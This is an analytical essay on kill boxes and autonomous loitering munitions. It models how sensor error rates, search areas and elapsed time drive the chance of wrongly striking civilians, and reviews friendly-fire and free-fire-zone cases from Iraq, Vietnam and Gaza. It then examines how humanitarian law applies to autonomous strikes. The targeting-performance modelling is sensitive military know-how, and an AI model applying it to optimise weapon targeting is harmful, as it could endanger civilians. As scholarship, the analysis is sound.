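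If the search stops at a radius of 1 unit, with the sensor setting unchanged, the equations give 57% and 25%. The chance of a right strike falls only slightly, because the ground beyond 1 unit holds 96% of the lookalikes but has only about a 14% chance of containing the target. A tight boundary therefore helps most around a recent, reliable sighting. If the target could be anywhere, a tight boundary mainly makes the weapon strike less often.

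### Place and target profile

If the weapon searches ground with one lookalike per 20 square kilometres instead of two per square kilometre, the chance of a wrong strike falls to 1%. The chance of a right strike rises from 26% to 33%, because the weapon is less likely to use its warhead on a tractor before it reaches a tank.

Jacques reports that earlier analyses found the "false target attack rate" to be the most critical factor in these munitions' success. This rate, *pr* in the model, is the number of false targets the munition would attack per square kilometre. He stresses that it depends on the place and on the target sought. It should be far lower for a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in a desert than for one looking for a command van around a motorway junction. In his example of a single target in 50 square kilometres, the chance of success falls rapidly once the rate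 passes 0.01 per square kilometre, which is half the rate in the starting case above.

An error rate measured in one place is therefore a poor guide to the risk in another. Even if a manufacturer truthfully reports that its weapon made almost no wrong selections over a desert range, the same software could be dangerous near a town.

The table also overstates the benefit of choosing empty ground, because it lowers *r* while keeping *t* the same. Army supply trucks use the same roads as civilian lorries, so a commander who avoids the lorries may avoid the trucks too. Choosing empty ground works best for targets that have a reason to be away from civilians, such as a missile launcher hiding in the desert.

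A stricter target profile lowers *p*, but it usually lowers *q* as well. Kish and colleagues calculate this trade-off for an area with about 50 false targets and 5 real ones. The setting that maximises attacks on real targets gives a 79% chance of attacking a real target and a 16% chance of attacking a false one. Capping the chance of a false attack at 10% lowers the chance of attacking a real target to 71%.

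In that example, wrong attacks can be cut sharply with only a small loss of right ones, partly because real targets are plentiful. With one target among an average of 25 false ones, the best setting gives 53% right attacks and 32% wrong ones, and capping wrong attacks at 20% lowers right ones to 48%. Rosario plots the best chance of a right attack for each permitted chance of a false one. He suggests that such bounds could help commanders and policymakers decide whether to use a munition. The curve would make the choice explicit, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

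### The last look

In the model's last case, a crew checks each selection before the weapon strikes, rejects 90% of the wrong ones and lets the search continue. The chance of a wrong strike falls to 4%, the same as with the stricter profile, but the chance of a right strike is 32% instead of 22%. The crew does better only because in the model it never rejects a real target. A tired or hurried crew that caught half the errors would leave the chance of a wrong strike at 18%.

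Engineers have also found this check useful in systems that do not carry out strikes. In *Simulation Based Performance Modeling for a Warfighter in the Loop Minefield Detection*, Rajagopal, Agarwal and Ramakrishnan argue that automatic recognition of minefields in aerial images needs a person to reduce false alarms, even where its detection rate is satisfactory.

A second machine could make the final check on a target before a strike. Jacques simulates two munitions on the same path, where both attack only if the second confirms the first one's selection. At a high false target attack rate of 0.05 per square kilometre, and with an 80% chance that a warhead destroys its target, confirmation raises mission success from 20% to 49%. At a rate of 0.005, it lowers success slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejects a real target.

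*Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) finds the same pattern with larger groups. At a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre, the same as in the starting case, munitions working alone make an average of 3.72 false attacks per simulated run. Confirmation by other munitions reduces this to 0.41 and raises the number of targets killed from 1.39 to 1.78. Sharing target locations alone does not have this effect. At the same rate, munitions that join one another's attacks without confirming the target do best when set to attack nothing. *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001) likewise concludes that joint attack alone cannot compensate for a high false target attack rate.

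These gains depend on the second munition making its mistakes independently of the first. Jacques and Dunkel both use a fresh random draw for each look, which is optimistic for two munitions running the same software, since they may make the same mistakes.

### How time adds to the risk

Time affects the risk first through *S*. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip half a kilometre wide searches 50 square kilometres an hour, so it covers the 25 square kilometres of the starting case in half an hour. In the two hours the kill box is open, it could search 100 square kilometres, less than a third of the box, and the chance of a wrong strike would be 54%. In this case the time available limits the search, and the size of the box hardly matters. Halving the period would reduce the risk, but cutting the box by a third would only change which ground the weapon searched.

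The weapon's sensor may also become more or less strict during the flight. Kish and colleagues calculate the best schedule for a munition with no cap on false attacks and find that it should accept weaker matches as the flight goes on, because a munition with little ground left to search gives up few later chances if it wastes its warhead. This final "go for broke" tactic, as they call it, makes sense for a designer who counts only targets hit, but it puts the civilians whom the munition meets last at the greatest risk. A cap on false attacks flattens the schedule, and varying the setting improves the chance of a correct attack by less than 4% in the two examples with evenly spread targets, so a designer would lose little by keeping the setting fixed.

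Information about the target also goes out of date. Gillen describes a missile launcher that drives away after firing. Since it can go in any direction, the area that might contain it grows with the square of the time elapsed. At 40 kilometres an hour across open ground, it could be anywhere within 314 square kilometres after 15 minutes and within 1,257 after 30. Doubling the time since the sighting therefore quadruples the search area, which then contains four times as many lookalikes but still only one target.

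Information about civilians also becomes less reliable over time. Suppose a drone finds an area empty, and groups of civilians then arrive at random, on average one every five hours (0.2 an hour). The chance that none has entered after *h* hours is exp(−0.2*h*).

| Time since the last look | Chance that nobody has entered |
|---|---|
| Half an hour | 90% |
| Two hours | 67% |
| Four hours | 45% |
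| Nine hours | 17% |

The Harpy can fly for up to nine hours, but the relevant time starts when somebody last looked at the ground, which may be well before launch. If the staff's last images of a kill box date from noon and the box is open from two until four, the images are four hours old when it closes. A crew that looks at the road before bombing gets a current view of the ground it can see, but a weapon without a camera or a link cannot provide one.

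The risk depends as much on how often people arrive as on the length of the period. In a remote desert with one arrival every 50 hours, the chance that nobody has entered after nine hours is still 84%. Near a town, arrivals also vary with the time of day, so an hour that includes the opening of a market may be riskier than the whole night before it. Commanders have a legal duty to foresee such changes, and they could learn more from the local timetable than from an average rate.

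Newcomers to an area can be wrongly struck only if they look like a target or are close to one. But their arrival reduces the benefit of choosing empty ground. If traffic returns to a deserted road and *r* rises from 0.05 to 2, the chance of a wrong strike over 25 square kilometres goes from 1% back to 33%.

### What the model leaves out

**Shared errors.** The model assumes that each lookalike independently has a 1% chance of fooling the weapon. In practice, a particular make of tractor may fool it nearly every time. Jacques gives an example with three types of non-target, which a munition falsely reports as targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, averaging 10% across the mixture he assumes. Once one munition has falsely reported an object, the chance that a second will falsely report the same object rises to 14.5%, because the object is more likely to be of a confusing type.

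The effect can be much larger than this. If a second weapon had to confirm every selection, the 33% in the starting case would fall to about 0.4% if the two weapons' errors were independent, but would not change if they always made the same decisions. Jacques recommends different approach angles to make errors less alike. A different kind of sensor or a person with other information should help more, because a new angle does not remove a flaw in the software.

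**Enemy deception.** An enemy who learns the target profile can change the model's numbers. Camouflage lowers *q*, and decoys add false targets. Rosario and Schulz (2003), in *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory*, both count decoys along with misidentified objects. Their false target attack rates suit a study of wasted munitions but do not measure civilian harm, because a strike on a decoy tank kills no civilians. An enemy can also drive its trucks among civilian ones, which raises *r* where *t* is highest.

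**Clustering.** Civilians gather in villages, at markets and on roads. Suppose half of all 25-square-kilometre areas have four lookalikes per square kilometre and the other half have none. The average is still two, but the chance of a wrong strike is 54% in the crowded areas and zero in the empty ones. The overall average of 27% is lower than the model's 33% and describes neither kind of place. Schulz calculates the expected results for six arrangements of targets and false targets, some grouped around a centre, and uses them to check simulations. Clustering gives a commander's choice of area more effect on the risk, but it also means that a small error in the boundary, or in the weapon's estimate of its own position, can change the risk greatly.

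**Multiple shots.** A drone with a single warhead can make at most one wrong strike. A drone with enough ammunition to attack everything it selected would make 0.5 wrong strikes on average in the starting case, and would have a 39% chance of making at least one. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, extends the theory to vehicles with several or unlimited warheads. Launching more weapons also increases the number of wrong strikes that are possible. If ten one-shot munitions each searched a separate 25 square kilometres, they would make 3.3 wrong strikes on average, and if their errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 98%. If the munitions shared errors, the average would stay the same, but the wrong strikes would be concentrated in fewer operations, so some operations would have none and others would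 kill many people.

The model also counts any hit on a real target as right, even if the tank is parked beside a clinic.

The results are only as good as the values of *p* and *r*, which are hard to know. Kish and colleagues say that planners can take all the relevant values from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle (its units and equipment). That is too optimistic where civilians are concerned, because a list of enemy units does not include tractors or buses. Jacques, more cautiously, would estimate the sensor's error rate from test flights, vary the density of false targets with the terrain, and test how much the results change. Even the error rate is hard to establish, since no test programme can cover every vehicle, angle and kind of weather. Cheney and King, in *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, list "infinite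 test spaces" among the obstacles. If the true value of *p* were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the weapon would still reject 97 lookalikes in 100, but the chance of a wrong strike in the starting case would be 67%.

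## What has gone wrong in areas opened to fire?

In the model, a wrong strike happens because a sensor mistakes a tractor for a tank. In the best-known friendly-fire attacks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, aircrews hit their own side because somebody was wrong about where friendly troops were or what they looked like. Civilians in Vietnam and Gaza have died because soldiers took being inside a boundary as proof that a person was an enemy.

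### Friendly troops under attack in Iraq

On 23 March 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, two American A-10 attack aircraft fired on Charlie Company, a US Marine unit, at Nasiriyah in southern Iraq. The company had taken a bridge on the city's northern edge and was under heavy fire. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident*, which draws on the investigators' report, the company asked for close air support. A Marine air controller south-east of the bridge then cleared the A-10s to attack vehicles north of it, without realising they were Charlie Company's.

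Lowry (2004) explains in *The Battle of An Nasiriyah* that the controller did not know the company had crossed the canal. Lowry counts eight 500-pound bombs, three Maverick missiles and several gun runs. The air attacks lasted 15 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle*.

Eighteen Marines died in the battle and 17 were wounded. US Central Command's investigation attributed eight of the deaths to enemy fire, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). Investigators could not establish what killed the other ten, because the company was fighting the Iraqis at the same time. They could confirm only one wound from friendly fire. They blamed the incident on poor communications and a changing battle plan, and concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had.

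The controller was in effect treating the canal as a boundary with only Iraqis beyond it, and his information was out of date. The published findings do not mention a kill box. The A-10s were flying close air support, so they needed a controller's permission to release weapons, which is the safeguard that a kill box removes. The controller cleared them to attack the wrong target, and that one clearance covered repeated attacks.

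Five days later, two other A-10s attacked a British armoured patrol near Basra, killing Lance Corporal Matty Hull and wounding at least four other soldiers. The British vehicles carried orange panels to mark them as friendly. The pilots saw the panels and decided they were Iraqi missile launchers.

*War on video*, by Mair, Elsey and colleagues, examines how a US Air Force board questioned the pilots about their cockpit recording. On the recording, one pilot mentions the orange panels and asks the other whether there are friendly troops in the area. The board blamed "undefined or non-standard terminology" and asked the pilots at length about the phrase "well clear". A controller who says that friendly troops are well clear gives no distance, and a pilot looking at two groups of vehicles may apply the answer to the wrong one. British news reports noted that the pilots had asked the controller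 about friendly troops near some Iraqi vehicles to the north, but the patrol was to the west.

The American inquiry cleared the pilots. A British military board concluded that they had not followed procedures, because they fired without seeking clearance from ground controllers, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The pilot who fired had clearance from the other pilot, who was leading the flight. In 2007 a British coroner ruled the killing unlawful. He said the pilots should have flown lower to identify the convoy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soldier’s death under U.S. fire called criminal*.

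Clearer wording might have prevented the misunderstanding about where friendly troops were. But the unclear wording does not explain why the pilots attacked a second group of vehicles without asking the controller about it. Both had looked before firing, seen the marking that the coalition used to prevent such attacks, and explained it away. A crew could make the same mistake in a kill box where its last look is the main safeguard. The published findings on Hull's death concern the vehicles' identity and the controller's permission, however, so his death is not evidence of a kill box failure.

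The House of Commons *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that the British board took 14 months to report. Publication took another 20 months, mainly because the Americans were slow to declassify their findings. The committee found that the Ministry of Defence had produced 60,000 cards to remind personnel how to identify friend and foe, but had failed to hand them out in Iraq. The committee thought the cards could have helped to avoid the British friendly-fire incidents. That is doubtful in Hull's case, because the people who misidentified the vehicles were American.

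Boundaries also fail when soldiers don't know which side of the line they are on. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American cavalry squadron crossed the boundary between two army corps and fired at people around some buildings, mistaking them for enemy troops. It killed one American engineer, Corporal Fielder, and wounded another. GAO's *Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident* found that the leaders had not checked their own position. They had also broken rules against firing below the boundary and against firing unless fired upon, and following either rule would have protected the engineers.

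More accurate weapons do not stop crews from hitting the wrong people. Rasmussen, a US Navy commander, argues in the thesis *The Wrong Target* (2007) that precision had outpaced the ability to tell friend, neutral and enemy apart. Crews increasingly dropped bombs on coordinates that somebody else supplied. In December 2006 an American pilot in Afghanistan killed a British marine in a trench, despite having accurate satellite coordinates and a controller's permission. Rasmussen also cites a rough analysis in which aircraft attacking ground troops account for 37% of friendly-fire incidents from the Second World War to the 1989 invasion of Panama. The figure does not show how many of those attacks took place in areas that a commander had opened to fire.

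These cases unsurprisingly involve controllers and front-line troops rather than kill boxes. Commanders open kill boxes where they expect no friendly troops, so a crew that misidentifies a vehicle there is unlikely to hit its own side. It may still hit civilians, whose deaths armies have been much slower to investigate.

### Free-fire zones in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese forces declared large parts of the countryside free-fire zones. Once a South Vietnamese official, usually the province chief, had approved a zone, gunners and aircrews could fire into it without asking the local authorities again, on the assumption that friendly forces and civilians had left.

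Aircraft dropped leaflets and broadcast warnings telling villagers to leave. Sometimes troops removed the villagers. In January 1967, during Operation Cedar Falls, American and South Vietnamese forces took about 6,000 people out of Ben Suc and neighbouring villages in the Iron Triangle, a communist stronghold north-west of Saigon, and then destroyed the villages.

The area did not stay empty. Bernard Rogers, an American general who took part, later wrote that he flew over the Iron Triangle two days after the operation ended and saw many people cycling or walking about who "appeared to be Viet Cong", the communist guerrillas. Some may have been. But villagers also had reasons to return, including crops, family graves and bad conditions in the camps, and from a helicopter a farmer on a bicycle looks much like a guerrilla. An army could drop leaflets telling people to leave without giving them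 anywhere to live, and those who refused were not fighters just because they stayed.

In December 1965 the American command replaced the name "free-fire zone" with "specified strike zone". Its later rules defined such a zone as an area designated for a particular period, with no friendly forces or population inside. Under these rules, planners were to leave out populated areas unless they were in accepted Viet Cong bases. This exception weakened the rule where it mattered most, because civilians lived in and around those bases.

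Returning veterans described a looser practice, in which soldiers treated anyone unidentified in a zone as an enemy and shot people who moved after curfew without first checking whether they were hostile.

Nobody has a reliable count of the civilians who died in the zones. The historian Guenter Lewy estimated that around 220,000 of the people whom American and South Vietnamese forces reported as enemy dead, about a third, were civilians. He thought free-fire zones were an important factor. His figure covers battlefield reports from the whole war, so it cannot show how many people died because they were in a free-fire zone. Commanders were under pressure to produce high body counts, and a farmer killed in a zone with no official population could be counted as an enemy, leaving the mistake unrecorded.

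### Lines that people in Gaza could not cross

Israeli soldiers have described a similar presumption in Gaza during the war that began in October 2023. In March 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that commanders had set up "kill zones" around their positions and that troops shot people who entered. A reserve officer told the paper that in practice a terrorist was anyone the army had killed in the areas where it operated.

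In December 2024 soldiers told Haaretz that units in the Netzarim corridor, a strip that Israeli forces held across the middle of Gaza, shot anyone who crossed a line at its edge. Some soldiers called it the "line of dead bodies". One officer said that the army had announced killing 200 militants but had confirmed only ten of the dead as known members of Hamas.

In April 2025 Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, published accounts from the buffer zone along Gaza's border. A captain said anyone who crossed a certain line counted as a threat. The line was often unmarked. Asked how Palestinians could know where it was, the captain said they learned from the deaths and injuries of people who had crossed it. Other soldiers described orders to kill adult men and to fire near women and children to drive them away.

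The Israeli military denied that its forces fired without regard to who was there. It told Haaretz that its operations in the corridor followed orders and procedures that senior commanders had approved. It described the buffer zone as protection for the Israeli towns that Hamas attacked in October 2023. It also said it did not seek to harm civilians and followed international law.

Most of these soldiers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check every account, and Breaking the Silence campaigns against the occupation. But the witnesses served in different units and places and described much the same rule, so their testimony is good evidence that some units worked this way. It cannot show how many did, or whether the order came from the top.

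A UN commission of inquiry reported in September 2025 that Israeli forces had shot civilians on evacuation routes and in areas Israel had declared safe, although they knew civilians were there. Israel rejected the report. The finding concerns places other than those the soldiers described, so it supports their accounts only indirectly.

Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew behind a new boundary, the "yellow line". Within days they fired on a vehicle in Gaza City and killed eleven members of the Abu Shaaban family, seven of them children, according to Gaza's civil defence service. The military said the vehicle had crossed the line and kept approaching after warning shots. It began putting yellow markers on the ground a few days later.

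The table sets these practices beside a kill box as American doctrine describes it.

| | Kill box in doctrine | Vietnam free-fire zone | Gaza lines, as soldiers described them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To let aircraft and artillery attack without delay | To clear fire in advance and deny ground to the Viet Cong | To keep people away from troops and the border |
| Duration | A set period, often hours | Often months | As long as troops held the position |
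| Friendly ground troops | Outside, or inside a no-fire area | Outside in principle, though patrols entered | Close by, often doing the shooting |
| Meaning of a person's presence | None by itself; the crew must identify a military target | An enemy unless identified otherwise, by veterans' accounts | A threat, at least in the case of adult men |

### Do such zones weaken judgement about individuals?

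In *The Kill Box*, a chapter of his book on drones, the French philosopher Chamayou (2015) calls the measure "a temporary autonomous zone of slaughter". Under the official wording, aircraft may attack in a kill box without further coordination with the commander who established it, from which he concludes that "within a given cube, one may fire at will".

That conclusion does not follow. The wording removes a call to one commander, but the crew must still identify a military target.

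In *When the Enemy Is Everywhere* (Defense One, 2016), Scott Beauchamp imagines analysts tracing a suspicious telephone, commanders opening a kill box around it and soldiers killing everyone inside. He cites no case in which this happened. He also repeats a Pentagon statement that kill boxes had no formal doctrine, although by then the services had shared a manual on them for more than ten years.

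Defenders of the measure can use some of Beauchamp's own evidence. He quotes an Air Force major who said in 2003 that crews had to identify a target by eye before attacking in a kill box. Even a crew certain that a vehicle was not friendly might hold fire, the major said, because it could be an aid lorry or a farm vehicle. On this view, soldiers who shot people merely for being inside a zone were breaking the measure's rules, so their conduct is not an argument against it.

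Beauchamp's stronger point is that a kill box depends on crews judging who is a legitimate target, which is much harder in a guerrilla war. In 1991 and early 2003, crews were mostly looking for an army with recognisable vehicles. When guerrillas wear civilian clothes, a pilot may have no way to tell who is a fighter. A crew that followed the rules would then seldom fire, and commanders who wanted results would be tempted to accept weaker evidence, such as a person's movements or telephone calls.

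Chamayou worries about kill boxes that shrink and move. He cites a 2005 memo in which the president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, advised the US defence secretary that kill boxes could suit counterinsurgency because commanders could fit them to a city and open or close them quickly. Chamayou predicts that if a box can be the size of a room, a state could open one wherever it finds a person it wants to kill, even far from any war. He still wants war kept inside a defined area, and complains that the hunt for individuals has removed that limit. A boundary can restrain an army by forbidding force outside it, but it can also excuse attacks if soldiers treat everything inside as a legitimate target.

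The argument that soldiers broke the rules is convincing for a kill box with current information and a crew that can see its target. It is less convincing for Vietnam, where zones were officially defined as having no population. A soldier who saw someone there had to choose between the definition and what he saw. In Gaza, if the testimony is accurate, commanders ordered local units to shoot people who crossed the line, so better rules at headquarters would not have protected those people.

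Even a properly run kill box carries some of this risk. Because friendly troops must stay out, a crew may assume that anyone inside is an enemy, and no controller is there to question that assumption. Neither Chamayou nor Beauchamp compares similar attacks inside and outside a box, which would be needed to show that crews judge worse inside one. The case against free-fire zones and shoot-on-crossing lines is much stronger, because there the presumption of hostility also corrupts the record. When an army counts everyone it kills in a zone as an enemy, its reports show no civilian deaths, so a commander can't learn from them that the zone is full of civilians.

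Some soldiers resisted the presumption. Lawrence Wilkerson, who flew helicopters in Vietnam, recalled arguing with superiors and with his own gunners about free-fire zones. He once put his aircraft between a group of civilians and another helicopter that was about to attack them. On another occasion, one of his crew shot at a wagon with a little girl inside before Wilkerson could stop him.

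## Can one legal judgement about an area cover every strike in it?

Soldiers who shot people for being inside a zone relied on a decision about the area instead of judging each person in it. The law of war does not allow this in a kill box, where the crew must still judge each attack. An autonomous weapon has no crew, and lawyers disagree about who must judge its strikes, when, and how sure that person has to be.

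### The rules on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence.

| Article | Rule | Does it bind states outside the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| 51(4) | Forbids attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at one, and attacks whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires | Yes, as custom |
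| 51(5)(a) | Forbids bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a town, or a similar concentration of civilians, as if they were one | Yes, as custom |
| 51(5)(b) | Forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage | Yes, as custom |
| 52(2) | Limits military objectives to objects that contribute effectively to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite advantage at the time | Yes, though states differ on how far it reaches |
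| 57 | Requires constant care to spare civilians, and precautions before and during an attack | Yes, as custom |

The United States and Israel are among the states that have not joined the Protocol. Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as legally binding, still applies to them. The ICRC regards every rule in the table as customary. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) takes the same view of the rules on indiscriminate attacks, excessive harm and precautions. They add that the United States accepts the definition of a military objective but extends it to objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports. On that reading, a tanker lorry carrying oil for sale abroad could be a target.

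Land can be a military objective too. The ICRC gives a hill as an example of an object that may qualify by its location, and the United Kingdom declared when it ratified the Protocol in 1998 that a specific area of land could qualify. But the land has to meet the same test as a bridge or a depot. A 343-square-kilometre square that military staff have drawn on a grid would almost certainly fail that test, though a mountain pass that an enemy column is about to use might meet it.

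Under Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm will be excessive.

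Several of these duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon" an attack. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, says Switzerland objected to this wording at the drafting conference because it could burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. A very large majority of delegations, according to the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat in which a junior officer has to decide, so the wording covers both generals and pilots.

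The law judges each attacker on the information reasonably available at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) gives the example of a soldier clearing a trench, who may have to recognise that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, even though a pilot overhead could not be expected to see it.

### Two judgements in a kill box

A commander who opens a kill box owes a legal duty to the civilians inside it before any aircraft arrives. Opening the box is not an attack, because it does no violence to anyone. But the duty of constant care covers all military operations, which the 1987 commentary defines as any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat.

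For the ten-mile square in Iraq, the commander would have to ask who lives there, which roads they use between two and four, and whether crews could tell supply trucks from other traffic. If refugees were about to cross the square, the commander might have to move the box, shorten its hours or put a no-fire area over their road. This judgement covers only whether to allow attacks in the square at all.

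The crew then judges each truck. Schmitt and Thurnher note that when an attack was not planned in advance, the pilot or the ground commander often weighs the risk to civilians against the military advantage. If a crew bombed the road without identifying anything on it, the attack would breach Article 51(4), however carefully the commander had chosen the box, because it would not be directed at a specific military objective.

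Article 51(5)(a) matters if the box includes a town. Suppose the town has a barracks at one end, an ammunition depot at the other and a radar in between. Opening a box over it would not necessarily breach the rule, since crews could still attack the three targets separately. But the rule would prohibit aircraft or artillery from saturating the whole town on the ground that the three formed one military complex. If the same targets stood in empty desert, this rule would not apply, though the other rules would.

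A pilot does not always make the second judgement alone. Jensen cites a scenario by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof in which an F-16 pilot attacks a planned target through bad weather. The pilot never sees the target, and relies on the aircraft's systems and on an earlier review by a targeting cell that included a lawyer. Such attacks are common, and they show that the person who releases the bomb need not be the one who judges the target. But in Ekelhof's scenario somebody has examined that particular target, so the scenario does not show that a judgement about an area is enough.

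### When does an autonomous weapon attack?

When a unit launches a drone that can select targets and strike several times in one flight, Article 49 leaves open whether the flight is one attack or each strike is a separate one, and whether an attack begins at launch or when the drone selects a target. If the whole flight were one attack, a commander might judge it by its overall result. If an attack began only when the drone selected a target, the duties to verify and to weigh would arise when no person was there to carry them out.

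In the March 2026 version of its position paper, the ICRC argues that each instance in which the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object is an attack, and that each of these attacks begins at activation. Its main reason is that people must make the assessments the law requires, and they can no longer do so after activation. It also cites the 1996 treaty rules on landmines, which apply several of the rules on attacks when a soldier lays a mine rather than when someone sets it off.

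One person therefore has to judge many strikes at a single moment. The user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful, allowing for changes the user can reasonably foresee. Finding that most vehicles in the area are military would not meet this standard.

Taken literally, a duty to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply would rule out every weapon, because no sensor is perfect and there is always some chance of a wrong strike. The ICRC's own examples suggest a less absolute test, in which the user has to rule out only the errors that can reasonably be foreseen. The ICRC argues that it would be indiscriminate to send a weapon after enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike, or to activate a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it.

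The type of target matters so much in the ICRC's reasoning because a target's legal status can change while the weapon is flying. A tank is a military objective by nature and usually remains one throughout the flight, so a user can judge enemy tanks in advance as a class. The user can't do this for lorries, because a lorry that the enemy has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a military objective only while they are using it. An attack on that lorry could go from lawful to unlawful within an hour, though a sensor would detect no difference.

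On the ICRC's account, an attack begins when the weapon is activated. If the drone strikes in the last minute of an hour-long flight, an attack has been under way for the whole hour, but if it strikes nothing, it seems that no attack has taken place. This is awkward because nobody can count the attacks until the flight is over. Still, dating attacks from activation puts the legal duties on a person who can still refuse to launch. It also means the duty to cancel or suspend continues throughout the flight, so a user who learns that refugees have entered the area must stop the weapon if there is a way to do so.

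### Arguments for a looser standard

Schmitt and Thurnher oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, but they too think the decisive human judgement is made at launch. They would ask whether a reasonable commander would have sent the weapon into that area, given what it could detect and how quickly conditions there might change. A weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may still be lawful where there are no civilians. They compare such a weapon to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, which were too inaccurate to use lawfully against cities but could lawfully have been used against troops in open desert.

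They also accept that boundaries matter legally. If a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, its users must be able to confine it to an area, and arguably to a period, since few places stay empty of civilians for ever. The longer the weapon flies after a person last set its limits, the greater the risk of results the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes.

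They disagree with the ICRC about how much of the assessment software can make. Programmers could set a maximum expected harm for each type of target, for example one civilian for a tank in intense fighting, and the weapon would hold fire above that limit. More advanced software might raise the limit itself when it finds many tanks together. A person would then have judged the limit without judging each strike. The ICRC says people cannot delegate the judgement of whether an attack is lawful to a machine process. The disagreement makes no difference for many existing weapons. The original Harpy, for example, has no camera to count the people beside a radar, so the commander has to make the whole assessment before launch.

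Jensen goes further and finds no legal requirement for human judgement in selecting targets. Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a person to perform it, and that states have never agreed to such a requirement. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that human control could be useful but should not be "an end in itself". If a future machine could apply the rules better than a person, requiring a person would leave civilians less protected.

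That is a serious argument about future weapons, but it hardly applies to present ones. Jensen accepts that a state may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the rules. A munition that only compares shapes with a stored profile does not weigh civilian harm, so whoever launches it must do that beforehand. Jensen also reads "those who plan or decide" to include the commanders who order such weapons into battle, so people remain answerable even when software does the analysis.

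Wood argues that a machine cannot attack in the legal sense, because it makes no choices and only carries out a process that a person began. On this view, the person attacks by deploying the machine, much as a gunner attacks by firing a shell. This resembles the ICRC's position, but Wood treats the machine's mistakes differently.

Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with up to ten civilians among the soldiers inside, and assumes that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would mistake objects such as brooms for rifles. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be lawful too. The duty to minimise harm would normally require the attacker to choose the drone. In both cases, the attacker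 aims at the command centre and expects some civilians to die.

The dispute is about how the law classifies those deaths. An attacker may weigh incidental harm to civilians against military advantage, but no advantage can justify making civilians the object of attack or attacking indiscriminately. The drone's mistakes can therefore be weighed against the advantage if they count as incidental harm, but if expecting such mistakes makes the attack indiscriminate, it is unlawful whatever the advantage.

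Wood's example is persuasive, but it depends on the building. The attacker identified it as a specific military objective before launch, and the drone works only inside it. A munition that searches open country for enemy trucks has no such objective when it takes off, and the area may contain no enemy trucks. If it hits a farmer's lorry because its software took the lorry for a military truck, "incidental harm" is a strained description, since the lorry was the target itself and not something near it.

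The ICRC lists eleven states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, that assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole and not only from its separate parts. This makes sense where strikes depend on one another. For example, destroying six radars may open a corridor for bombers even though destroying only one might achieve little. The ICRC accepts the approach for strikes that belong to one concerted operation, such as an assault on an air defence system. It insists that the operation be a finite event with defined limits and that users assess unrelated strikes separately.

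An area and a period limit the strikes but do not connect them. Six trucks that happen to cross the same square on the same afternoon do not become one objective for that reason, though a plan to halt a particular enemy offensive might connect them. Adding up the military advantage of all the strikes affects only the judgement of whether civilian harm is excessive. It can raise the value of hitting a military truck, but it cannot make a civilian truck a military objective. A commander who adds up the advantage should also add up the expected civilian harm.

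### Radars at sea and trucks by a road

Suppose a navy launches four weapons over a 40-kilometre square of open sea, far from shipping routes. For one hour, they will attack any radar whose signal matches an enemy warship's air defence radar. The Protocol's rules on attacks apply at sea mainly when an attack could affect civilians or targets on land, but the customary law of naval warfare imposes similar duties, so the legal test is much the same.

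The commander has to know that the sea will stay empty. A merchant ship at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres in an hour, so for a one-hour flight a patrol would need to have searched at least that far beyond the area's edges just before launch, and for a six-hour flight at least 222 kilometres. The commander also has to know what else could match the target profile. Wood notes that anti-radiation missiles may home in on civilian radars, and a neutral navy might use the same radar model as the enemy.

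If those checks succeed, one judgement can cover every strike under all the positions, because the possible strikes are legally alike. Every strike the weapons could foreseeably make would hit an enemy warship with no civilians nearby. Schmitt and Thurnher give the high seas, far from navigation routes, as a place where a weapon that cannot distinguish military from civilian targets could be lawful.

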